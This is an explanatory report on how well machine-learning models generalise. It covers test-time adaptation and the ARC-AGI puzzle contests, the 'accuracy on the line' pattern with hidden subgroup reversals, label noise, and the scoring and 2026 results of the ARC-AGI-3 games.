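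Training on deduction puzzles transferred best to the other puzzles. It improved induction and abduction in nine of 16 comparisons each, while training on abduction improved deduction in only four and induction in five. On realistic tasks, such as detective puzzles and checking claims, the training raised scores by up to 14.6 points.

The ranking is much less clear on those realistic tasks. The smaller Qwen model's best average was 70.1% after training on deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction. It was trained on solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles, and the researchers did not remove wrong solutions. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement comes from learning correct deduction rather than, for example, learning to set out answers in a more orderly way.

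Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, tried to separate the general method from the details of each problem. Their models first learned from solutions to mathematical word problems that used variable names instead of numbers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones more heavily when the model had been confident in its intermediate calculations. This training raised average accuracy by 2.10 points on familiar sets of problems and 3.86 points on new ones, compared with the usual combination of worked solutions and reinforcement learning. The new sets were also mathematical word problems, so the gain shows transfer between similar tasks rather than to a new kind of reasoning.

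## Can a model learn a new task while it is in use?

In test-time adaptation, a system changes its behaviour once it is given a new task. Suppose the task comes with a few solved examples D. A fixed model ignores D and computes f_θ(x) from the input x and its weights θ, so it must already be able to do the task. An adaptive system can take D as input along with x and compute f_θ(D, x), or it can use D to compute new weights θ′ and answer with f_θ′(x). It can also search for a program that reproduces D.

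In a year, systems that learn while in use went from solving about a quarter of the grid puzzles designed to need a new rule each time to solving over nine-tenths. However, test results for the original system may no longer apply after it has changed.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The smallest change is to the text the model reads. In in-context learning, the prompt contains solved examples and the weights stay the same, so the model loses whatever it picked up once the prompt is removed. Llama 3 70B learned in context when it completed "A B A, C D C, E F ?".

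A model acquires the ability to learn from a prompt through training, and this ability has the same kind of limits as other trained abilities. Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network, for example, could learn new word meanings but still failed on SCAN's longer action sequences. In-context learning therefore still depends on training data, but the model needs experience of similar learning problems rather than of the task itself.

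### Adjusting weights without labels

New data often comes without answers. A hospital that installs a chest X-ray classifier may have thousands of films before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. Entropy minimisation uses the films alone to adjust the model, changing its weights to lower the average entropy of its predictions. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is zero when the model gives one answer a probability of 1, and highest when all answers are equally probable. Tent, a well-known version of the method, adjusts only the numbers that rescale and shift features inside the network. If a new scanner has made the classifier less confident, restoring its confidence may also undo the scanner's effect.

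Minimising entropy is risky because entropy measures confidence, not accuracy. A classifier that labels every film "pneumonia" with certainty has an entropy of zero, and training can produce such a classifier. Suppose the classifier turns a score z into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so gradient descent raises positive scores and lowers negative ones. Suppose also that six films from sick patients score +1 and four from healthy patients score −1, so all ten are classified correctly. If the method can only add the same number b to every score, b rises because there are more positive scores than negative ones. Once b passes 1, the healthy patients' scores are positive too, and accuracy has fallen from 100% to 60%. Every further step makes the classifier more certain that all ten patients are sick, and the entropy approaches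 zero.

Real methods adjust many numbers at once, but they can collapse in the same way. To guard against this, developers can periodically reset the weights or penalise the model for giving one answer too often. The penalty requires a rough idea of how common the disease is at the new hospital, which is what changes in label shift. Wang and colleagues consider such methods effective for mild shifts but unable to supply knowledge that the model lacks.

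### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Solved examples give a much stronger signal than unlabelled inputs. The usual test of how well a system learns from them is ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

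Each puzzle has a different rule, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The rules all use concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, left out puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. People can therefore solve every puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

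Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles contain every concept needed for its evaluation puzzles. Much of the difficulty is therefore compositional generalisation from very few examples.

### Test-time training on one puzzle

Suppose the hidden rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. One example shows a red cell dropping from the top left corner to the bottom left, and another shows a blue cell dropping from the top middle to the bottom middle. The new grid has a green cell in the top right corner.

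*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, handles such a puzzle. The team's system uses a language model with 4 billion parameters, retrained to write grids.

1. Build variants. The system makes 128 copies of the examples, combining eight rotations and reflections with 16 ways of exchanging the colours. After a quarter-turn clockwise, the cells slide left instead of falling. Every grid in a copy changes in the same way, so each copy still has one consistent rule.
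2. Fine-tune. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, by going through the copies once. The model's original weights don't change.
3. Generate. It shows the model the new grid in 16 views and collects every answer with a probability above 0.2. At most four answers per view can pass. For a ten-by-ten grid, the probabilities of the chosen colours must average about 98.4% per cell.
4. Undo the variants. It turns each answer back and restores the colours, so a cell at the left edge of the turned grid is at the bottom again.
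5. Vote. An answer's score is the number of times the search found it, minus its average negative log probability in eight fresh views. The two best answers become the two attempts that the contest allows.

An answer that appears 11 times with an average negative log probability of 0.5 scores 11 − 0.5 = 10.5, while one that appears four times with an average of 1.2 scores 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. Voting works because mistakes that depend on direction or colour tend to differ between views. It doesn't help against a wrong rule that rotates with the grid. If both example grids are three rows high, "move down two rows" fits them as well as "fall to the bottom", and on a taller grid all 16 views might agree on the wrong answer.

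In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), training a fresh adapter on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at test time raised accuracy, but when the examples had wrong outputs, the gain disappeared and accuracy was 2%. Test-time training does not require a language model. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats the puzzles as images and trains a Vision Transformer on ARC data alone, relying on test-time training for new puzzles.

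### Small networks that refine an answer

A recursive network applies the same few layers repeatedly to its own draft. The Tiny Recursive Model, for which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 paper award of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, keeps a draft answer y and a second list of numbers z for intermediate results. Given the puzzle x, it computes

z ← f(x, y, z), several times, and then y ← f(y, z),

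and repeats the whole cycle. Like a looped Transformer, it gets more computation out of the same parameters. With only 7 million of them, it solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

Recursion may not be what matters most. Vakde got almost the same results, 44% and 7%, from a small ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its training data included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and each puzzle had its own learned vector. This is test-time training on all the puzzles together instead of one at a time.

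Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a stronger model of this type, with 75 million parameters. The network receives each cell's row, column and grid number, so it doesn't have to recover the layout from a string of symbols. Training it to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 from about 70% to 76%. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one processor. The model solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and eight such models together solved about 22%.

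This model, too, had trained on the example pairs of its test puzzles, so the 76% doesn't show how it would do on a puzzle it first saw after training. The score does show that broad pretraining is unnecessary for most of ARC-AGI-1. The steep drop on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that learning single rules from ARC data helps little when a puzzle combines several.

### Searching for a program

A system can also keep the network's weights fixed and write a new program for each puzzle. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a language model writes the first programs, and a genetic search varies and recombines them to try to improve their fit to the examples. When a program reproduces every example exactly, the system runs it on the new grid. People can read such a program, and the examples provide a strict check. A wrong rule can still pass, because a program such as "move down two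 rows" may reproduce every example even when the intended rule is different.

AlexNot, built by Case and Danger, uses no neural networks. It searches for the program that gives the shortest description of the examples, counting both the program's length and its errors. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

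That score is only a few points below the 75-million-parameter transformer's, and AlexNot needs no training. But its designers hand-coded much of what the transformer had to learn. Case and Danger rank the score alongside the top three of the 2025 contest, where third place took 12.6%. This comparison favours AlexNot because the contest used hidden puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones when designing a system.

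Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's model and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods do better together. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% in four runs by Nguyen and Trinh, who found that scores from identical runs of this kind of system have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. A gain of two or three points in one run is therefore weak evidence.

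### How the contest score reached 91.25%

Contest systems run without internet access on four modest graphics processors and have 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of 12 minutes of one processor's time per puzzle.

The 2024 contest used ARC-AGI-1, on which the best score before the contest was 33%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The winners, the ARChitects, reached 53.5%. They used a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, made altered copies of the puzzles, and chose answers that agreed across different views of a puzzle. NVARC's system, which follows the same design, won in 2025 with 24.03%. The score was lower because the contest had moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2.

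On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won with a score of 91.25%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target. Chen developed the system with Simon Frieder, and it ran offline using open-source AI.

The most detailed measurements of what raises the score come from Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the same contest and reported 189 runs on half of the hidden puzzles:

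| System | Score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, with test-time training | 29.0% |
| The same, first trained further on real ARC puzzles | 31.7% |
| The same, with better use of the four processors | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a pretrained reasoning model, at the start | 26.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning and with a better answering procedure | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger reasoning model, with a tool that checks programs | 56.7% |

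The largest gains came from pretrained models that reason at length before answering. The 27-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of its improvement to how they ran it. They capped the length of its reasoning, gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program that they could check against the examples. The result was about what the original model achieves without a time limit, 42.4%, which means much of the work went into making the model fast enough to finish within 12 hours.

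The evidence for synthetic puzzles is more mixed. They made up about 90% of the 104,539 puzzles behind NVARC's model, so they may have been important in 2025. But when Nguyen and Trinh added 95,993 of their own, no resulting model beat the one trained further on real puzzles only. As with CLIP, the make-up of the data mattered more than the amount. Nguyen and Trinh's puzzles clearly differed from real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and each puzzle applied a single rule in a fixed order of stages.

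These runs can explain only part of the rise, because even the best is almost 35 points below Chen's score. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but we can't tell from a ranking how much each contributed, or how much came from better pretrained models. Pretrained models had improved a great deal. Months before the contest ended, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without the contest's limits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The winning code is public, so others can remove one component at a time and measure how much the score drops.

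Some of the progress also came without pretraining. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score.

### Can agents exceed what any fixed model covers?

The program checker is a tool outside the model. Wang and colleagues argue in their position paper that such tools are essential because some inputs lie beyond a "parameter coverage ceiling", where no practical change to the weights would produce a good answer. Some of these questions, they say, need information that is in neither the weights nor the new inputs, such as a law passed last week. Others need exact computation, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers.

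One proposed remedy is an agent that diagnoses how an input differs from the training data, chooses among several responses, uses outside resources such as search or a calculator, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. If R is the set of inputs the model can handle alone and E is the set outside resources can handle, the agent can handle R ∪ E, which is at least as large as R.

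The argument about missing information is sound, because training on chest films cannot teach a model about a drug approved yesterday. The argument about computation is weaker. Wang and colleagues only sketch a proof, and the sketch relies on experiments in which networks failed at long arithmetic. A fixed model can also do much more computation than a single pass allows by writing out its steps.

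The union is also true by definition, as they acknowledge, and it assumes that the agent always picks the right response. Suppose a model alone is right on 80% of questions, and a search tool would fix half of the rest. If the agent always chooses correctly whether to search, accuracy is 90%. If it also searches on a quarter of the questions it would have got right alone, and bad documents make all of those answers wrong, accuracy drops to 70%.

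The ceiling also doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. A system that looks up documents for every question gets past the ceiling too, but it isn't an agent by the paper's definition because it neither chooses nor checks. The ceiling therefore supports using outside resources, but evidence for the full loop has to come from experiments. Wang and colleagues concede that many of the successful systems they cite have only some of the four abilities.

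ARC results support checking in particular, but ARC makes checking easy because every puzzle comes with solved examples, and a program can be tested on them before anyone relies on it. A new chest X-ray comes with no such examples. The software around a model can still matter a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, it changed one model's score by 30 points.

### What a test covers when the system changes

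The guarantee from a held-out test applies only to a fixed model. A model that trains on every new task keeps changing, so a test of its original weights may be weak evidence of how well it will answer later.

The procedure can stay fixed, however. NVARC's system starts each puzzle from the same weights with a fresh adapter, so earlier puzzles don't affect later ones. A developer can therefore test everything from the example pairs to the submitted answers as one function. The score estimates accuracy on new puzzles from the same source, subject to sampling error. For Chen's 91.25% on 120 private puzzles, that error is about five points either way.

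An earlier test of a model no longer applies if the model's changes accumulate. When a hospital's classifier updates itself on every batch of films, its weights in June depend on all the patients since January. Two hospitals that installed the same version will have different classifiers by June, and the January test covers neither. The developer would have to test the current weights again on labelled films, or reset them often enough that they stay close to the tested ones.

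Adaptation also makes the system depend on whoever supplies the new material. The same training method that helped when the outputs were right led to the 2% accuracy when they were wrong, so a test with correct examples doesn't show how the system will perform with faulty ones. Agents have this problem even when their weights never change, since an update to the document collection can add a wrong document along with last week's law. Wang and colleagues reply that people can inspect a retrieved document but have nothing to inspect when a model makes a mistake unaided. That makes errors easier to trace if the system records what it read, but someone still has to check the documents. An approval would therefore have to cover the rules for changing the system and the sources it may learn from, as well as the version that passed the test.

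## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on new data. Across thousands of image classifiers, those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy too, and on a suitable scale the relation is close to a straight line. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line". The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, so a developer can't rule out spurious cues by choosing a model with a high ordinary test score. The line describes average accuracy over all the new cases, and the most accurate models can still do worst on a large group of them. Many standard tests also lack the kind of shift that would expose a spurious cue.

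### A straight line across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They trained many models on each data set, then plotted each model's accuracy on held-out cases against its accuracy on cases from a different source.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend in plain percentages has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so the transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. On this scale,

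Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

If a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a line fitted to accuracy on familiar data explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Longer training, different settings and more data from the same source moved models along the same line. Researchers use a line of this kind to measure CLIP's effective robustness.

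Even early results included cases where accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy on new data. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect tumours in breast tissue images from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose two equally common classes form round clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Suppose the new source multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the first centre a distance β in a random direction Δ and the other centre the opposite way. Substituting these into the formula gives

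Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so θ·Δ is close to zero. All the classifiers then fall near a line with slope α/γ.

This argument fails if the shift is related to what the models have learned. When Δ points against a cue, θ·Δ is most negative for the models that rely on the cue most, which may also be the most accurate on familiar data. A change in the shape of the clouds can also make the line fit less well. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, the line explained 93%.

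### Tests that cannot expose a spurious cue

The coloured digits show what a test needs in order to reveal reliance on a cue. Consider models that follow colour on a random share w of the images and shape on the rest. Their accuracy in the pooled training domains is 75 + 10w percent. If colour matches the label in c percent of the test images, their test accuracy is

75 + (c − 75)w percent.

With c = 80, the models that rely most on colour, the spurious cue, do best in both training and testing. With c = 60, following colour alone is 15 points less accurate than following shape alone, and with c = 10, as in the original test, 65 points less accurate. Relying on colour therefore lowers test accuracy once colour is a less reliable cue than shape, even if its correlation with the label doesn't reverse.

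In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a spurious correlation. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a similar condition, which requires the spurious correlation in the new data to reverse or become weak enough relative to noise. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears.

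The researchers call a benchmark misspecified if it fails these conditions. As Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains, a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on such a benchmark. The researchers audited data sets from two leading collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. To find more that are well specified, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

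This weakens the DomainBed comparison's conclusion that no specialised method clearly beat tuned ERM, because a method that removes a spurious cue can't gain from doing so on a test where the cue still works. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) adds that in many of the vision tasks researchers use, a single classifier does well in every domain. Results on these tasks provide little evidence about cases where the best classifier differs between domains.

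However, a "misspecified" test is only unreliable for exposing spurious cues. Its score may still be a good estimate of accuracy on that new source. The lack of a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data is also weak evidence that a test is well specified, since pixel noise weakened this relationship in CIFAR-10 without reversing any known cue.

### Opposite trends inside one average

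Even when accuracy on new data rises in a perfect line with accuracy on familiar data, the trend can reverse within a subgroup of the new data. Suppose three models read 1,000 X-ray films from a new hospital, 700 from its wards and 300 from its emergency department. The models that do best at the old hospital rely most on a cue that fails in emergency films, so they could do worst on those 300 films and still do best overall.

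| Model | Old hospital | New hospital, ward films | New hospital, emergency films | New hospital, all films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 50% | 78% |

Every five-point gain in accuracy at the old hospital comes with a four-point gain at the new one. Someone who saw only the first and last columns would choose model C, which misreads half the emergency films. If more than half of all the films were emergency films, model A would have the highest overall accuracy.

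Here the hospital knows which department each film came from. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, a method for finding such groups when nobody has labelled them. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure their ID accuracy.
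2. Record which of the new cases each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of cases, S, and search for the S cases on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long. OODSelect instead gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)².

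The penalty keeps the total weight close to S, and the weights tend towards 0 or 1. Salaudeen and colleagues counted a subset as reversed if the correlation was below −0.3. The largest reversed subsets they report are:

| New data | Cases | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
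| Tumour images, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected X-rays. For the wildlife camera photographs, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset included infrared photographs and partly hidden bobcats, while the photographs left out were more like the training data, such as daylight shots of bobcats in the centre of the frame.

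### Could the reversals come from selection?

OODSelect searches for reversals, so it could find accidental ones. With enough cases to choose from, the better models will get some wrong by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the cases with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. On the chest X-rays, the reversal persisted even when the two sets came from different architecture families, though its strength changed. Rank correlations gave similar results, so the reversal wasn't due to a few unusual models.

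Random subsets kept the full data's strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Among the cases that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than pick out difficult cases. The subsets OODSelect chose at different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict.

These checks make it unlikely that the reversals arose by chance, but they don't show that a spurious cue caused each one, because wrong labels in the test data could have the same effect. An accurate model will usually disagree with a wrong label, while a poor model will sometimes match it by luck. Testing on new models doesn't rule this out, because accurate models would disagree with the same labels. The comparison with the most misclassified cases doesn't rule it out either, because nearly every model gets those cases wrong,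 which leaves little difference between models to measure.

It is also unclear what the selected cases have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that chest X-ray models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or an enlarged central chest area. But one such pleural label was only modestly more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). When the researchers used language and vision models to describe the selected photographs in other data sets, the results were inconsistent.

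The size of a reversed subset is easy to misread because the subset can include films that follow the usual trend. In the example with three models, adding 200 ward films to all 300 emergency films gives accuracies of 70%, 68% and 66% on the combined 500. Half the new films now form a reversed subset, even though the 200 ward films follow the usual trend. Similarly, a negative correlation on 77% of the chest X-rays does not mean that better models did worse on 77% of patients.

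Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations don't establish this, though it is possible. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the best model on average may be far from the worst on the subset. The researchers also wrote in the preprint that the overall line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

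Vision-language models that had no extra training on these tasks showed no such reversal. Their accuracy on the familiar data correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

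### Reversals on whole data sets

A reversal can also appear without any selection of cases. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and repeatedly retrained the last layer, varying the random seed and the length of training. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another.

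Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the longest-trained classifiers and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Many studies also keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy, which discards versions that might do better on OOD data.

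In further tests with standard training methods, Teney and colleagues found reversals to varying degrees in four of five other data sets. On Waterbirds, the point in training with the highest ID accuracy often did not have the highest OOD accuracy. Reversals therefore occur in data sets researchers commonly use, but Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common they are in practice.

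### Noisy labels can reverse the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that memorising wrong labels can reverse the usual positive relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious cue for the type of site. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and the networks fitted every training label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among networks that did not fit every label, the relation was still positive but weaker. On coloured digits, the relation was also positive with few wrong labels and negative with many.

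A model can't fit a wrong label using only the features that determine the right one, so it also puts weight on nuisance features, which have no bearing on the class. Each weight may be small enough to do little harm on familiar data, but the effects add up when a shift changes many of these features in ways that favour the wrong class.

Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score falls by an average of 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, which is enough to reverse positive answers with scores of 3 or less. If the movements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues guarantees that at least 1 − e⁻², or 86%, of those answers will change. With only 20 such features, the score would fall by an average of 1, and an answer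 with a score of 3 would usually stay positive.

More data doesn't necessarily help. In the simulations, enlarging a training set with noisy labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise. The theorem assumes that the shift works against the model's weights, and a 50% error rate is extreme. But some label errors are likely whenever a program extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, as with the NIH chest X-rays. Early stopping is an easy precaution, and it also helped group DRO.

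### What a buyer or regulator can infer

An average OOD score estimates accuracy on one new source with one mix of cases. It is useful for predicting performance on similar sources and for choosing between models when average accuracy is the priority. The ID score is also useful when the shift is mild. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found that ID accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, though not infallible. When the classes changed, ID accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor.

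High average accuracy doesn't show that a model ignores spurious cues, because the cues may still have worked in the new data. It also doesn't rule out high error in small groups. If the overall error is e and a group makes up a share s of the cases, the group's error can be as high as e/s. With an overall error of 5%, a model could be wrong for a quarter of the patients in a group that makes up 20% of the total, and for every patient in a group that makes up 5%.

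A buyer can ask for separate scores for each important group, and for cases in which a suspected cue is missing or misleading. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, these cases would include X-rays of patients who don't yet have a chest tube. Each group needs enough cases to give a useful estimate. An accuracy of 80% measured on 50 X-rays has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points on 1,000 X-rays.

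The buyer should also ask how the developer chose the model. A developer who discarded every version with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy may have discarded one that does better on these groups.

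## What do scores on deliberately unfamiliar tasks show?

A test that resembles a model's training data can't show whether the model can handle new kinds of task, so some researchers design tasks unlike anything in that data. The most prominent example of 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 100% in November. Most of that rise came from improvements in the models themselves, though practice on similar games probably helped. The same model's score can differ by 16 to 48 points depending on its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and keeps its memory. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence against memorisation, because nobody had the answers, but they don't show how often a model succeeds.

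### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gave the solver worked examples of each rule, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to gather evidence by acting.

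The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different from one another, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are hidden and harder, and they share few mechanics with the public ones. According to ARC Prize, a prize-winning contestant found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

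The foundation states that people can solve every game, meaning only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game on first sight solved it. ARC-AGI-2 used the same two-person threshold.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions taken by a middling successful player, such as the third-best of five who completed it. If the AI completes the level in a actions,

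level score = (h / a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If people need ten actions and the AI needs a hundred, the score is (10/100)², or 1%. In practice, the foundation saves money by stopping a model at five times the human count, so this level would earn nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose the baseline is ten actions on every level, and an AI completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) / 15, or about 11%, even though it completed three of the five levels.

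A low score can therefore mean that the AI used more actions than people do or that it failed to finish. An overall score of 30% could come from completing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people, or from matching people on the early levels and getting no further. People can also score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%, which is hard to reconcile with Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

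Counting actions discourages brute-force search. StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest, searched blindly among the actions that changed the picture. Scarfe says in an interview with the Tufa Labs team that its score collapsed once the organisers began to count actions.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the games came out in March 2026, the four leading models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models, and from Faisal's report of the foundation's December 4 announcement.

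| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

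The foundation's table doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but it was probably the adapter, since the model scored 81.2% without it. All these scores are for hidden games.

Many other models still score very low. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. The rise reflects the strongest models at each date, and a cheaper model from the same developer may not show the same rise.

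### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that each scored below 0.5%. AI coding tools compared each model's recorded reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and pour paint to copy the target picture.

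The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. The resemblance was a spurious cue, and the models used their actions to test rules from a different game.

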